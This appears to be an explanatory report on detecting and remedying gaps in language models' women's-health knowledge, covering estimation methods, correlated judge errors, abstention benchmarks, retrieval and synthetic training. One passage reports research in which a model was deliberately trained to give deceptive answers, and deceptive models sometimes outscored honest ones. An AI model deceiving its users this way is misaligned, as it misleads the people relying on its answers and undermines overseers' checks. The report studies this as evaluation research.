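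The 0.0% for health almost certainly doesn't mean that GPT-4.1 has an enormous gap there. Mathematics also came to 0.0%, although GPT-4.1 can answer many mathematical questions. The software follows names, such as from a film to its director and then to the director's home town. "Vulvar pain" is not a name, so the software may never query the model about it. A sample of 1,000 is also too small to measure a rare category. Even with no health subjects in the sample, their true share could be up to about 0.3%, or some 18,000 subjects.

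Ghosh and colleagues interpret the narrow content as a critical gap in the model's knowledge. The evidence fits the simpler explanation that the method collects much more of some kinds of knowledge than others. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced GPTKB, says that such a database gives only a lower bound on what a model knows, because a better prompt might bring out more.

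The database's figures on gender also need careful reading. Among statements of a person's gender, there were 1.16 women for every man, compared with about 0.2 in Wikidata. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this partly to deliberate efforts to reduce bias in the model. But GPT-4.1 gave a gender for only about 22% of people, and it may do so more often for women. The politicians whose gender it stated included about three women for every man, which is far from the real ratio. The number of women in a database also doesn't measure how much a model knows about women's bodies.

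An area with few statements in the database may reflect poor recall even when the model has stored the facts. When the database said that one person was married to another, it contained the reverse statement only 16% of the time. The team asked GPT-4.1 for 100 of the missing statements, and it got 9 right. The model had recorded each marriage in one direction but usually could not produce the reverse, like the models that failed Calderon and colleagues' reversed questions.

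To make the method more useful for medicine, a researcher could start with a list of organs, diseases and drugs, let the software follow medical concepts as well as names, and ask for the same properties each time. Comparing the number of correct statements about each organ would then show where the model's knowledge is limited. The researcher would need to check the statements, because only about 75% of GPTKB's were true according to a model that compared them with web search results.

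### Asking patients and clinicians

All these methods depend on text that already exists, but patients often know about problems that nobody has written up. The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative founded in 2004, has an established procedure for collecting them. It brings together patients, carers and clinicians concerned with one condition, and surveys a wider group about what they want to know. The organisers then remove the questions that existing research reliably answers and have participants rank the rest. People at a final workshop agree on a top ten.

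In 2017, a partnership on endometriosis in the UK and Ireland published its top ten research questions, including what causes the condition, whether a cure is possible, and whether doctors could diagnose it without surgery. These are gaps in the research record, so no model could have learned complete answers to them.

The full list of questions is more useful for testing models than the top ten, because the ranking favours broad questions that matter to many people. The check against existing research separates questions with a reliable answer, which can test whether a model has learned it, from questions without one, which can test whether its response makes clear that nobody knows. Lumos AI's experts instead started from mistakes in models' answers, so their benchmark covers only subjects they thought to ask about.

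Surveys miss people too. A woman with undiagnosed endometriosis is unlikely to answer a survey about it. Patients also can't easily notice a difference that appears only when women are compared with men. A woman who feels drowsy the morning after taking zolpidem may ask about the drowsiness, but she can't tell from it that men clear the drug faster.

### Estimating how many gaps remain

Researchers also need to estimate how many gaps they have missed. They can use capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch another batch. If few fish in the second batch have marks, the lake probably contains many more. Similarly, if two teams search for gaps separately and few gaps turn up in both searches, there are probably many more to find.

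Suppose the first team finds 40 gaps and the second finds 30, of which 12 are on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it found 30% of all the gaps, its own 30 must be 30% of the total, so there are about 100:

total ≈ (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together, the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different gaps, which leaves about 42 that neither team found. The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on the 12 shared gaps. A standard margin-of-error formula gives a range of about 65 to 130 for the total number of gaps.

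The teams also have to agree on what counts as a gap and when two gaps are the same. If 10 of the first team's 40 gaps were mistakes, and none of those were on the second team's list, the estimate would fall to (30 × 30) / 12 = 75. If the teams did not notice that two differently worded entries described the same gap, the overlap would be too small and the estimate too high.

The most serious problem is that the calculation assumes the teams search independently. Two teams of doctors who used the same textbooks will tend to notice the same omissions. If that raised the overlap from 12 to 20, the estimate would drop to 60, and the teams would believe only ten gaps were left to find.

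Shared education can also hide gaps from both teams without changing the overlap. Suppose there are 200 gaps, but the teams' training lets them recognise only 100. Of those, the first team finds 40, the second finds 30, and 12 overlap by chance. These are the same figures as before, so the estimate is still 100, but 142 gaps remain unseen instead of 42.

Adding a team with a different background can expose a blind spot that the medical teams share. If a group of patients can recognise all 200 gaps and finds 25 of them, or one in eight, it should also find about one in eight of the first team's 40, which is five. Comparing those two lists gives an estimate of (40 × 25) / 5 = 200 gaps. The large difference between this and the medical teams' estimate would be a sign of the blind spot. It wouldn't prove that 200 was correct, because patients and doctors may look in different places, which would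 make the overlap too small and the estimate too high.

Using several AI models as the teams has the same weakness. Song and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's results on questions chosen to expose GPT-4o's errors correlated strongly with GPT-4o's own (0.917). Models from different companies agreed less, but they are still trained on much of the same web text.

A related method estimates how much of a model's knowledge hasn't yet appeared in its answers. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked nine models to name diseases, 50 at a time, in 3,000 requests. They checked the names against a medical catalogue of 11,872 diseases and merged different names for the same disease. They counted how many diseases appeared once, twice and so on in each model's answers, and used a version of the Good–Turing estimate to predict how many more would appear in a hundred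 times as many answers.

GPT-4o named 589 diseases, and the method estimated a total of 1,096, including those it had not named. Llama 3 70B named 1,777, with an estimated total of 7,564. Including unnamed items can change which model appears to have more knowledge. GPT-3.5 named more mathematical theorems than GPT-4o (868 versus 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 versus 1,189).

The researchers tested the method by hiding part of their data and predicting what it contained. The predictions were accurate, but they covered at most three times as many answers as the method had seen, far short of a hundred times as many. Some of the totals are hard to accept as measures of knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 686 diseases, compared with 3,002 for a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters. Claude could almost certainly have described many diseases that it would rarely put on such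 a list. The method seems to measure the variety of a model's lists at least as much as its knowledge. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* also acknowledges that naming something doesn't show that a model understands it.

Both kinds of estimate miss things that have almost no chance of turning up, such as a disease that a model would never list or a gap that no team could recognise. The check against a catalogue adds another limit, because a real disease that the model named would not count if it was missing from the catalogue. It is safer to treat the estimated number of unseen gaps as a minimum, at least when the teams have similar backgrounds.

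### What the rules require and what developers do

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify gaps or shortcomings in their data that would prevent the system from complying with the Act, and to work out how to address them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. High-risk systems include software that prioritises emergency patients and many AI-based medical devices.

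The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the start dates depend on whether that amendment is in force.

Article 10 doesn't prescribe a method for finding gaps. A company might check that half of the patients in its data are women and still overlook a symptom that nobody recorded. The duty also doesn't automatically cover a general chatbot that people ask about their health. Developers of general-purpose models have separate obligations, including publishing a summary of their training content. The summary can list the main sources, but readers can't tell from it whether those sources contain a particular fact.

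The STANDING Together recommendations, which an international group of researchers, clinicians and patients published in 2024, are voluntary and more specific to medicine. Under the recommendations, people who compile health datasets should document which groups the data includes and leaves out, along with its known limitations. Developers who use the data should check how well their systems work for different groups. This advice is easier to apply to a database of patient records, where each entry describes a person, than to a web corpus, where most documents about a disease don't describe any particular patient.

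AI companies have published some relevant work, though much of it concerns bias. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google, addresses harms and biases in language models. A model without these problems could still lack a fact about women. Song and colleagues' Wikipedia search involved two researchers who work on AI at Amazon, but the paper doesn't show that Amazon uses the method on its own products.

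Yandex checked which useful web pages were missing from its own corpus, which is closer to a search for gaps. A developer could do the same with questions from patients' surveys and pages about women's health.

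## Judging answers without a gold standard

Most tests of medical knowledge compare a model's answers with a textbook, a guideline or a clinician's answer. On a neglected subject, the reference may have the same gap as the model, and the test then marks the model's error as correct.

Suppose testers ask 100 yes/no questions and the reference answers are right 80% of the time.

| Model | Answers that are right | Answers that match the reference |
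|---|---|---|
| Copies the reference | 80% | 100% |
| Makes its own, unrelated errors | 90% | 74% |
| Makes no errors | 100% | 80% |

The second model matches the reference when both are right (0.9 × 0.8 = 72%) and when both are wrong (0.1 × 0.2 = 2%), for a total of 74%. It scores 26 points lower than the copier even though it is more accurate. Even a perfect model would score only 80%, because it would disagree with the reference whenever the reference is wrong.

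Medical statisticians have long known about this problem. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) points out that computer diagnosis looks worse than it is when researchers treat a physician's diagnosis as the truth. Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of articles evaluating diagnostic tests had no well-defined gold standard, and warn against assuming that a senior clinician is always right.

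If testers know how accurate the reference is, and its errors are unrelated to the model's, they can correct the score. With r as the reference's accuracy,

model's accuracy = (agreement − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1)

For the second model this gives (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 90%, which is right. For the copier it gives 133%, which is impossible, so the testers can at least tell that something is wrong. With a worse model, they might not notice. If a model repeated all 20 of the reference's errors and added 20 of its own, it would be right 60% of the time and match the reference 80% of the time, but the formula would put its accuracy at 100%.

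### Estimating accuracy from several imperfect raters

On a neglected subject, testers usually don't know how accurate the reference is. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of several observers of the same patients without knowing the true answers. Applied to a set of questions, a simple version works like this:

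1. Treat the majority answer to each question as provisionally true.
2. Calculate how often each rater departs from it.
3. Work out the most probable answers again, giving more weight to the raters with fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

Hui and Walter found that two raters are enough if they judge two groups in which the condition is not equally common. This leaves six unknowns: each rater's false-positive and false-negative rates, and the share of people with the condition in each group. The two raters' results can combine in four ways, which gives three independent figures per group, or six in total, as many as there are unknowns.

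They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were infected, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. These error rates were close to those from an earlier study of 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, in which the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3% of cases.

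Hui and Walter suggest males and females as a possible pair of groups, but their two-test calculation assumes that each test has the same error rates in both groups. A guideline based on trials in men would probably be wrong more often about women, so choosing these groups would mean assuming that the difference testers want to measure doesn't exist. Testers could instead use two sets of questions about women, one where most true answers are probably yes and another where most are probably no.

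Both methods also assume that raters make their errors independently. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But a textbook, a doctor who studied from it and a model trained on it can share the same errors. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they will all agree on 52% of yes/no questions, and about 98% of those unanimous answers will be right. If all three learned from the same book, they may agree on every question and still be right only 80% of the time, in which case the calculation would detect no errors.

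Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five tests on 500 people. Assuming that the tests erred independently gave biased results when four of them tended to err together. Treating the fifth test as perfect also gave biased results, even when the errors were independent. Keddie and colleagues therefore recommend allowing for shared errors even when researchers aren't sure there are any, since doing so reduces precision only slightly.

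AI researchers have started to do the same for panels of model judges. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) give an example with three judges in which a calculation that assumes independence assigns near-certainty to the wrong answer, even though it uses the correct error rate for each judge. They also prove that adding more judges does not always help. Their alternative estimates how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, and it did better than the older methods with six judges on three real datasets.

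But any such method needs some information about the truth. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that without assumptions about how models' errors are related, their votes alone provide no information about how many answers are right. The same votes could occur whether none or all of the answers were right.

Checks against known answers can narrow the range. Suppose a judge model accepts 74% of another model's answers, and earlier checks showed that it accepts at least 90% of right answers and rejects at least 80% of wrong ones. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the share of right answers is then between

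(0.74 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.80 = 67.5% and 0.74 / 0.90 = 82.2%

This holds however the errors are related, but only if the judge is as accurate on the new answers as it was on the checked ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the text it is given, so testers can't in general carry them over from one AI agent to another. The error rates may well differ between medical subjects too. A judge that doctors had checked on heart disease in men might accept many more wrong answers about vulvar pain, so doctors would need to check a random sample of the vulvar pain answers too.

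### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models are poor candidates for independent raters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions.

| | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both models were wrong | 60% | 42% |
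| Same wrong answer expected by chance | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, the comparison counts them as sharing an error. This would happen more often with more accurate models.

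Newer models still tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Voting can still help when models' errors are less closely related. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between models can be a better guide to correct reasoning than a model trained to check each step, and that the decisive condition for this is that the models' errors are unrelated.

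Shared mistakes also distort the scores that model judges give. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers as the key for marking others. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. A judge that has learned the male default for Tarn disease would likewise mark down a model that correctly names vulvar pain.

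Choosing a judge from another company doesn't solve this. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models without a reference answer. The judges gave higher marks to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models give the same correct answers. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

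Giving the judge a reference answer helps, because it then only has to compare two texts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) withheld the reference answers to produce judges with high error rates. The judges in WHBench, the women's health test by Maurya and colleagues, were given the clinicians' reference answers, so shared errors between models are less of a problem there, but the marks depend on what the clinicians know.

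### What a panel of experts can add

For each WHBench question, four to six members of an expert panel wrote answers without seeing each other's. Several independent answers are better than one clinician's because they reveal disagreements, which a group discussion might hide. The panel included fertility nurses, gynaecological surgeons and orthopaedic surgeons with general medical training, so the person who knew most about a question could easily have been in the minority.

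In a structured process such as the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity reduces the influence of senior members. The later rounds can correct slips and let one expert point the others to a study, but they also pressure a well-informed minority to give way. The organisers should therefore keep the first-round answers.

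The reasons for a disagreement matter more than the number of votes on each side. If experts disagree because some haven't read a new trial, the trial may settle the question. If they have all read the same studies and still disagree, as researchers do about why women have higher levels of zolpidem than men, the reference answer should be that the cause is disputed. Asking each expert for a source also shows how much independent support an answer has, since five doctors who cite the same trial of men have provided only one piece of evidence about women.

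Unanimity is harder to interpret. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a common measure of disagreement among model judges is zero both when all of them are right and when all of them are wrong. Measuring disagreement among doctors has the same limitation.

### Rewarding knowledge that few people have

In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec published a scoring method, the Bayesian truth serum, that can favour a minority answer. People answer a question and also predict how others will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

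score = log(actual share / predicted share)

Suppose we ask 100 doctors whether numb fingers are usually the first sign of Tarn disease in women. Seventy say yes, and they expect 90% of doctors to agree. The other 30, who have treated many women with the disease, say no. But they know the textbook answer is yes, so they expect 80% of doctors to say yes.

| Answer | Average prediction | Actual share | Score |
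|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 87% | 70% | −0.22 |
| No | 13% | 30% | +0.84 |

A majority vote would pick "yes", but this method favours "no", which is correct. Prelec's version averages the predictions differently, but that barely changes these figures. The method works here because the minority know both the truth and the common belief. It would also favour a false rumour if 30 doctors believed it and the other 70 had never heard of it. If researchers had studied only men and no doctor had noticed the difference, there would be no correct minority for the method to favour.

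Peer prediction is a related method that doesn't ask people to make predictions. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) explains it using the example of scientific peer review. A good paper should get mostly favourable reviews, so each review is evidence about whether the others will be favourable. The editor can reward reviewers for how well their reviews predict each other's, without knowing how good the paper is.

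*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied this to language models. A small model estimates the probability of one model's answer, first without seeing a second model's answer to the same question and then after seeing it. The second model's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. For example, if its answer raises the probability from 20% to 60%, it scores log(0.6 / 0.2), or about 1.1.

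The method was good at exposing deliberate deception. Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using these scores, which came from a model with only 135 million parameters. The retrained model recovered most of its lost accuracy. In some tests, however, deceptive models scored better than the others once they made up at least half of the group.

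The method is less suitable for finding gaps in knowledge. The correlation between its scores and accuracy was 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues say that it works better for reasoning than for recall. Their theory also concerns whether models report what they believe, and a model that honestly repeats the male default is reporting what it believes. If every other model answers "numb fingers", the correct answer for women may do little to help predict their answers, and so may get a low score.

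Researchers have also looked for unexpected answers within a single model. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, adapted the idea behind Prelec's score to select answers from GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. The method improved accuracy by up to 24 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but it did not help in every case, and both models are now very old.

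### What consistency checks can and can't find

If a model answers "yes" both when asked whether women need a lower dose of zolpidem than men and when asked whether they need the same dose, at least one answer is wrong. A tester can detect the error without knowing which answer is wrong.

Numerical answers allow stricter checks. In the hypothetical trial of 800 men and 200 women with Tarn disease, numb fingers were the first symptom in 70% of all patients. If a model says the rate was 80% in men and 50% in women, its figures must be wrong, because they give an overall rate of 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%. The true rates, 80% and 30%, pass the check. But so do incorrect rates of 70% for both sexes, which a model that had learned the male default would probably give.

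Consistency was a weak predictor of accuracy in Qiu and colleagues' tests. The correlation between consistency scores and correct answers ranged from −0.02 to 0.15, depending on which model did the scoring, while scores from a 7-billion-parameter judge model reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues note that correlations with a right-or-wrong result tend to be low even for a good measure, but consistency still did worse than the best alternatives.

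Testers can use these checks to find unreliable answers with little effort, and then have people examine them. Passing the checks is only weak evidence that an answer is right, because a model that has thoroughly learned a false claim will repeat it however the tester words the question.

### Testing models on later findings

Testers can also ask a model about something that researchers discovered only after its training ended. The people who wrote its training text couldn't have known the result, so the model can't have memorised it. The testers have to turn off web search and make sure that no early version of the result was online before training ended.

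The closest examples come from forecasting. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), 12 models estimated probabilities for 31 yes/no questions about future events. Their combined forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from those of 925 people, although 31 questions are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), research on models' forecasting has focused on accuracy rather than on whether different models make the same errors, which matters more for an inherited gap.

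In medicine, testers could list clinical trials that haven't yet reported results and ask, for each one, how likely it is that women will have more adverse reactions than men. They could then score each forecast by its squared error, where p is the probability and the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

error = (p − outcome)²

A forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09 if the answer is yes and 0.49 if it is no. Always saying 50% gives a squared error of 0.25, so a model with useful knowledge should average less than that. If models did much worse on questions about women than on similar questions about men, this would suggest a gap that no existing reference could have revealed.

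Trials that pooled women and men would give testers no separate result for women to check a model's answers against. A new finding can also be wrong. A tester who used the 2023 count of nerve fibres in the clitoris as the correct answer would have marked down a model whose estimate matched the much lower 2024 count. A model that fails to predict a measurement may not be at fault, since before 2023 the best answer was that nobody had counted the fibres in humans.

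### Marking how an answer describes the evidence

Testers often can't establish the truth about a neglected subject, but they can usually check whether an answer correctly describes the existing research. Suppose nobody knows how well a drug works in women, but the published trials report that 800 of the 1,000 participants were men and that the results were pooled. Testers can then confirm from the papers that "tested mainly in men, with no separate results for women" is a correct answer.

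A model has to recognise when the evidence doesn't support a firm answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some had no known answer, while others rested on a false premise or left out necessary details. The best response was to express uncertainty, ask for the missing details or point out the problem.

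Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at declining to answer unanswerable questions. Two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less often, on average, than the versions without it. They often made up the missing details, and sometimes gave a definite answer even when their reasoning expressed doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models can represent internally that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to say so.

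The exception was questions with no known answer, which the models generally handled well. Such questions may be easy to recognise because people have often written that nobody knows the answer. When findings from men are treated as the default, the training text contains an answer with no indication that it comes from men. The models did worst on MediQ, a medical dataset, where they almost never recognised that a case lacked necessary details.

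These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have improved. *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning* (Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues, 2025) introduced MetaMedQA, a multiple-choice test in which some questions are unanswerable and others lack the correct option. The paper found that models often failed to recognise the limits of their knowledge. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) tested two later models on MetaMedQA's 1,373 questions.

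| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Recognised that the correct option was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Recognised that the question was unanswerable | 25.9% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-4.1-nano on every measure, but it still missed over 40% of the unanswerable questions and was very confident in many of its wrong answers. The comparison exaggerates the progress between generations because GPT-4.1-nano is a small, cheap model.

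Existing medical benchmarks give little weight to how well models handle uncertainty. In WHBench, three of the 23 criteria concern certainty, evolving evidence and appropriate uncertainty, and a model that fails all three loses about 11 percentage points. The two judges also often disagreed about how well answers handled uncertainty. More specific criteria would probably help, since "expresses appropriate uncertainty" leaves each judge to decide what is appropriate.

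### A marking scheme for one drug question

Suppose a healthy 35-year-old woman asks what starting dose of zolpidem the FDA recommends for her, and why. Testers could mark the answer as follows:

| The answer says that | Points | Check against |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended dose for women is half the earlier standard dose | +2 | Current drug label |
| Women have higher blood levels than men after the same dose | +2 | Studies of blood levels |
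| Researchers disagree about how much of this body weight explains | +1 | Papers on both sides |
| She should take the full earlier dose | −3 | Current drug label |
| Body weight is the whole explanation | −1 | Papers on both sides |
| Drugs in general are poorly studied in women | 0 | No check needed |

An answer that included the first three points would score 5. One that gave the right dose but said that women need less simply because they weigh less would score 1. One that only warned about poor research on women and told her to ask a doctor would score 0, because it is better than an answer recommending the full dose but much worse than one giving her the available information.

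The marker, whether a person or a model, should quote the sentence that earns or loses each point, so that someone else can check the decision. The scheme also needs a date, because the third and fifth rows would have to change if a new study settled the question of body weight.

A full test would use many drugs, including some that researchers have studied thoroughly in both sexes. Otherwise a model could score well by giving the answer "tested mainly in men" for every drug.

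## What fills a gap

The right remedy for a gap depends on how it arose. For the five routes in the Tarn disease example, the most promising remedies are these:

| How the gap arose | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| Never studied | New research on women |
| Not reported separately | Reanalysis of the original study files |
| Rarely repeated | Retrieval, or training on many rewritten versions |
| Filtered out | A filter that keeps medical pages |
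| Crowded out | Retrieval, or more text that states the rarer fact |

Only the first two add new knowledge, while the others help a model use facts already on record.

### Letting a model search

Retrieval suits rare and recent facts because a single document can be enough if the search finds it. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, asked three chatbots with web search about the subjects of 20 new reviews from Cochrane, whose experts try to find every relevant study on a medical question. The average response cited 39% of the studies in the matching review. GPT-5.5 cited 63%, Claude Sonnet 5 cited 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro cited 17%.

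The chatbots were more likely to cite large studies. Each doubling in a study's size was associated with 50% higher odds that at least one response cited it, so a study of 1,000 people had nearly four times the odds of a study of 100. If research on a neglected condition consists mostly of small studies, chatbots will probably miss more of it. However, Liu and colleagues told the chatbots not to use review articles. In ordinary use, a chatbot could read the relevant Cochrane review, if one exists.

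Retrieving documents doesn't guarantee a better answer. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts checked each stage of a standard retrieval system. Only 22% of the passages it retrieved were relevant, and together they covered a third of the statements a correct answer needed. Retrieval made GPT-4o's answers up to 6% less factually accurate. Discarding irrelevant passages and rewording the search helped on harder exam questions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be better at ignoring irrelevant text.

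Trials in women's health have also had mixed results. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that searches 87 guideline documents on a phone without an internet connection. The search usually found the passages it needed, but on average they did not improve the answers of the small model on the phone. Its answers were specific when the guidelines contained the right passage and vague otherwise. Better instructions made more difference. They cut the share of answers that only said to see a doctor from about 33% to 3%.

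*mamabench and mamaretrieval* (Ren, 2026) grades passages from 0 to 6 because a passage can be on the right topic and still not answer the question. For a question about alternative doses of iron and folic acid, a footnote with the exact substitute tablet scored 6, while advice on encouraging women to take their tablets scored 2.

*HerHealthGPT* (Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval and extra training, separately and together, using Qwen3.5-9B and the 540 English messages from the group's earlier test.

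| Version of the model | Identified the type of concern | Sent "see a doctor" cases to routine care | Asked a question when details were missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.9% | 71.8% | 85.6% |
| Original with retrieval | 56.1% | 73.6% | 66.7% |
| Extra training | 54.1% | 52.9% | 0% |
| Extra training and retrieval | 59.3% | 56.9% | 0% |
| Extra training and passages meant for other cases | 53.1% | 59.2% | 0% |

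In the control (last row), passages meant for other cases did not help the model identify the concern, so the gain from 54.1% to 59.3% came from the content of the right passages, not just from a longer prompt. Retrieval did not clearly improve the model's judgement of urgency, which the team again measured with labels from a keyword program.

If researchers have studied Tarn disease only in men, even a perfect search will return some of the 4,000 documents that give numb fingers as the first sign. The model will then cite those documents in its answer, which may make the male default more convincing.

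### Training on specialist text

In the same experiment, extra training on about 10,500 examples reduced the share of "see a doctor" cases sent to routine care from 71.8% to 52.9%. But the model stopped asking follow-up questions, probably because its training examples went straight to an answer. Albattra and colleagues partly solved this by letting the original model decide when to ask. They chose that solution after seeing the test results, so it needs a new test.

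MenstLLaMA, a specialist model for menstrual health, shows how much the choice of judge matters. In *Menstrual Health Education Using a Specialized Large Language Model in India*, Adhikary, Motiyani and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn 88 documents and an existing set of questions into 1,985 questions with answers, and then to expand these to 23,820 by rewording. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the result.

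MenstLLaMA scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on a measure of similarity to experts' answers (0.911 against 0.896). Clinicians who compared answers without knowing their source often preferred MenstLLaMA's even to the experts', but the experts had written theirs from memory, which weakens the comparison. Twelve doctors and trainees who tried the chatbot rated its correctness at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 4.1 from 200 volunteers. The doctors noticed, for example, that it gave outdated World Health Organization advice on iron supplements, which many volunteers would not have known had changed.

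Companies also sell specialist models, and their claims need independent testing. According to Startups Magazine's *New model outperforms popular AI in women's health*, Aneira Health says its model answered 72% of 2,337 questions on obstetrics and gynaecology correctly, against 70% for a mainstream model, a difference of about 47 questions. If each model had answered a separate set of 2,337 questions, a gap of two points could easily be due to chance. Comparing models on the same questions can be more precise, but the article doesn't give the figures needed to check whether chance could explain the gap.

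According to the article, Aneira's model also uses "context" from clinical documents, which sounds more like retrieval than training. The test compared it with models including o1-preview and o3-mini, which are now old. In the same test, large general models beat older medical ones such as Google's MedLM, so specialist training did not make up for a weaker starting model.

### Rewriting scarce documents

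A model learns a fact more reliably from many different wordings, as Allen-Zhu and Li found with invented biographies. If a fact appears in only four papers, a developer can have another model write the missing variety. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, did this with 265 articles and short books:

1. A language model lists the important people, places and concepts in a document.
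2. It writes a new text about how each pair or group of three is related, according to the document.
3. The developer continues pretraining the target model on the new texts.

Writing one text about each pair and each group of three among ten concepts in a document produces 165 new texts, from 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. This method turned 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. After training on the new texts, Llama 3 8B answered questions about the original articles without access to them, and achieved 80% of the improvement that access would have given. Simple paraphrasing worked much less well because the extra versions soon added little variety.

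For Tarn disease, one new text might start with the disease and describe vulvar pain, while another might start with a woman in pain and lead to the disease. The second could help models answer reversed questions, which they often get wrong. Rewriting could also help when a common claim crowds out a rarer one. If 600 new texts were added to the 60 documents on the women's symptom, the 4,000 other documents would outnumber them by about 6:1 instead of 67:1.

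In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) got better results by training models on both rewritten documents and questions with worked answers. The models beat retrieval in five of six settings, including both with medical documents, and by an average of 2.6% across all six. Adding retrieval to the trained models increased the gain to 9.1%.

Larger models needed less synthetic text to match retrieval. On a set of fictional stories, a model with 14 billion parameters needed about 102 times as much synthetic text as original text, while one with 1.7 billion needed 813 times as much. If the same ratios held for medical papers, four papers of 5,000 tokens each would require about 2 million synthetic tokens for the larger model and 16 million for the smaller one.

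None of this adds a measurement. Yang and colleagues describe their method as rearranging knowledge. The generated texts can state a connection that the original document only implies, but all 165 rest on the same evidence as the original. If a developer generated texts about the 2023 count of nerve fibres in the clitoris and left out the much lower 2024 count, a model trained on them would learn the 2023 figure very well, but that figure would still come from five tissue samples.

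### Keeping medical pages in the corpus

When a filter has removed accurate pages, the developer can restore them without new research. The main difficulty is keeping pornography out. One solution is to use a blocklist only to flag pages, and have a classifier read those pages and decide which to remove. One version of the filter in *Deep Ignorance* used this method to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon while keeping ordinary biology. For C4, the classifier would have had to read only about one page in twelve.

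The classifier needs suitable training examples, which could include clinic leaflets, breastfeeding advice and patients' descriptions of symptoms, all labelled as pages to keep. A developer could then count the documents about each condition on a list, before and after filtering, to see how many it removes. Quality filters need the same check.

In the Tarn disease example, even a better filter that restored all 120 documents mentioning the women's symptom would leave them outnumbered by about 33 to one. Filters also can't restore pages that nobody collected, which were the largest loss in Yandex's study, so developers need to gather more medical sources too.

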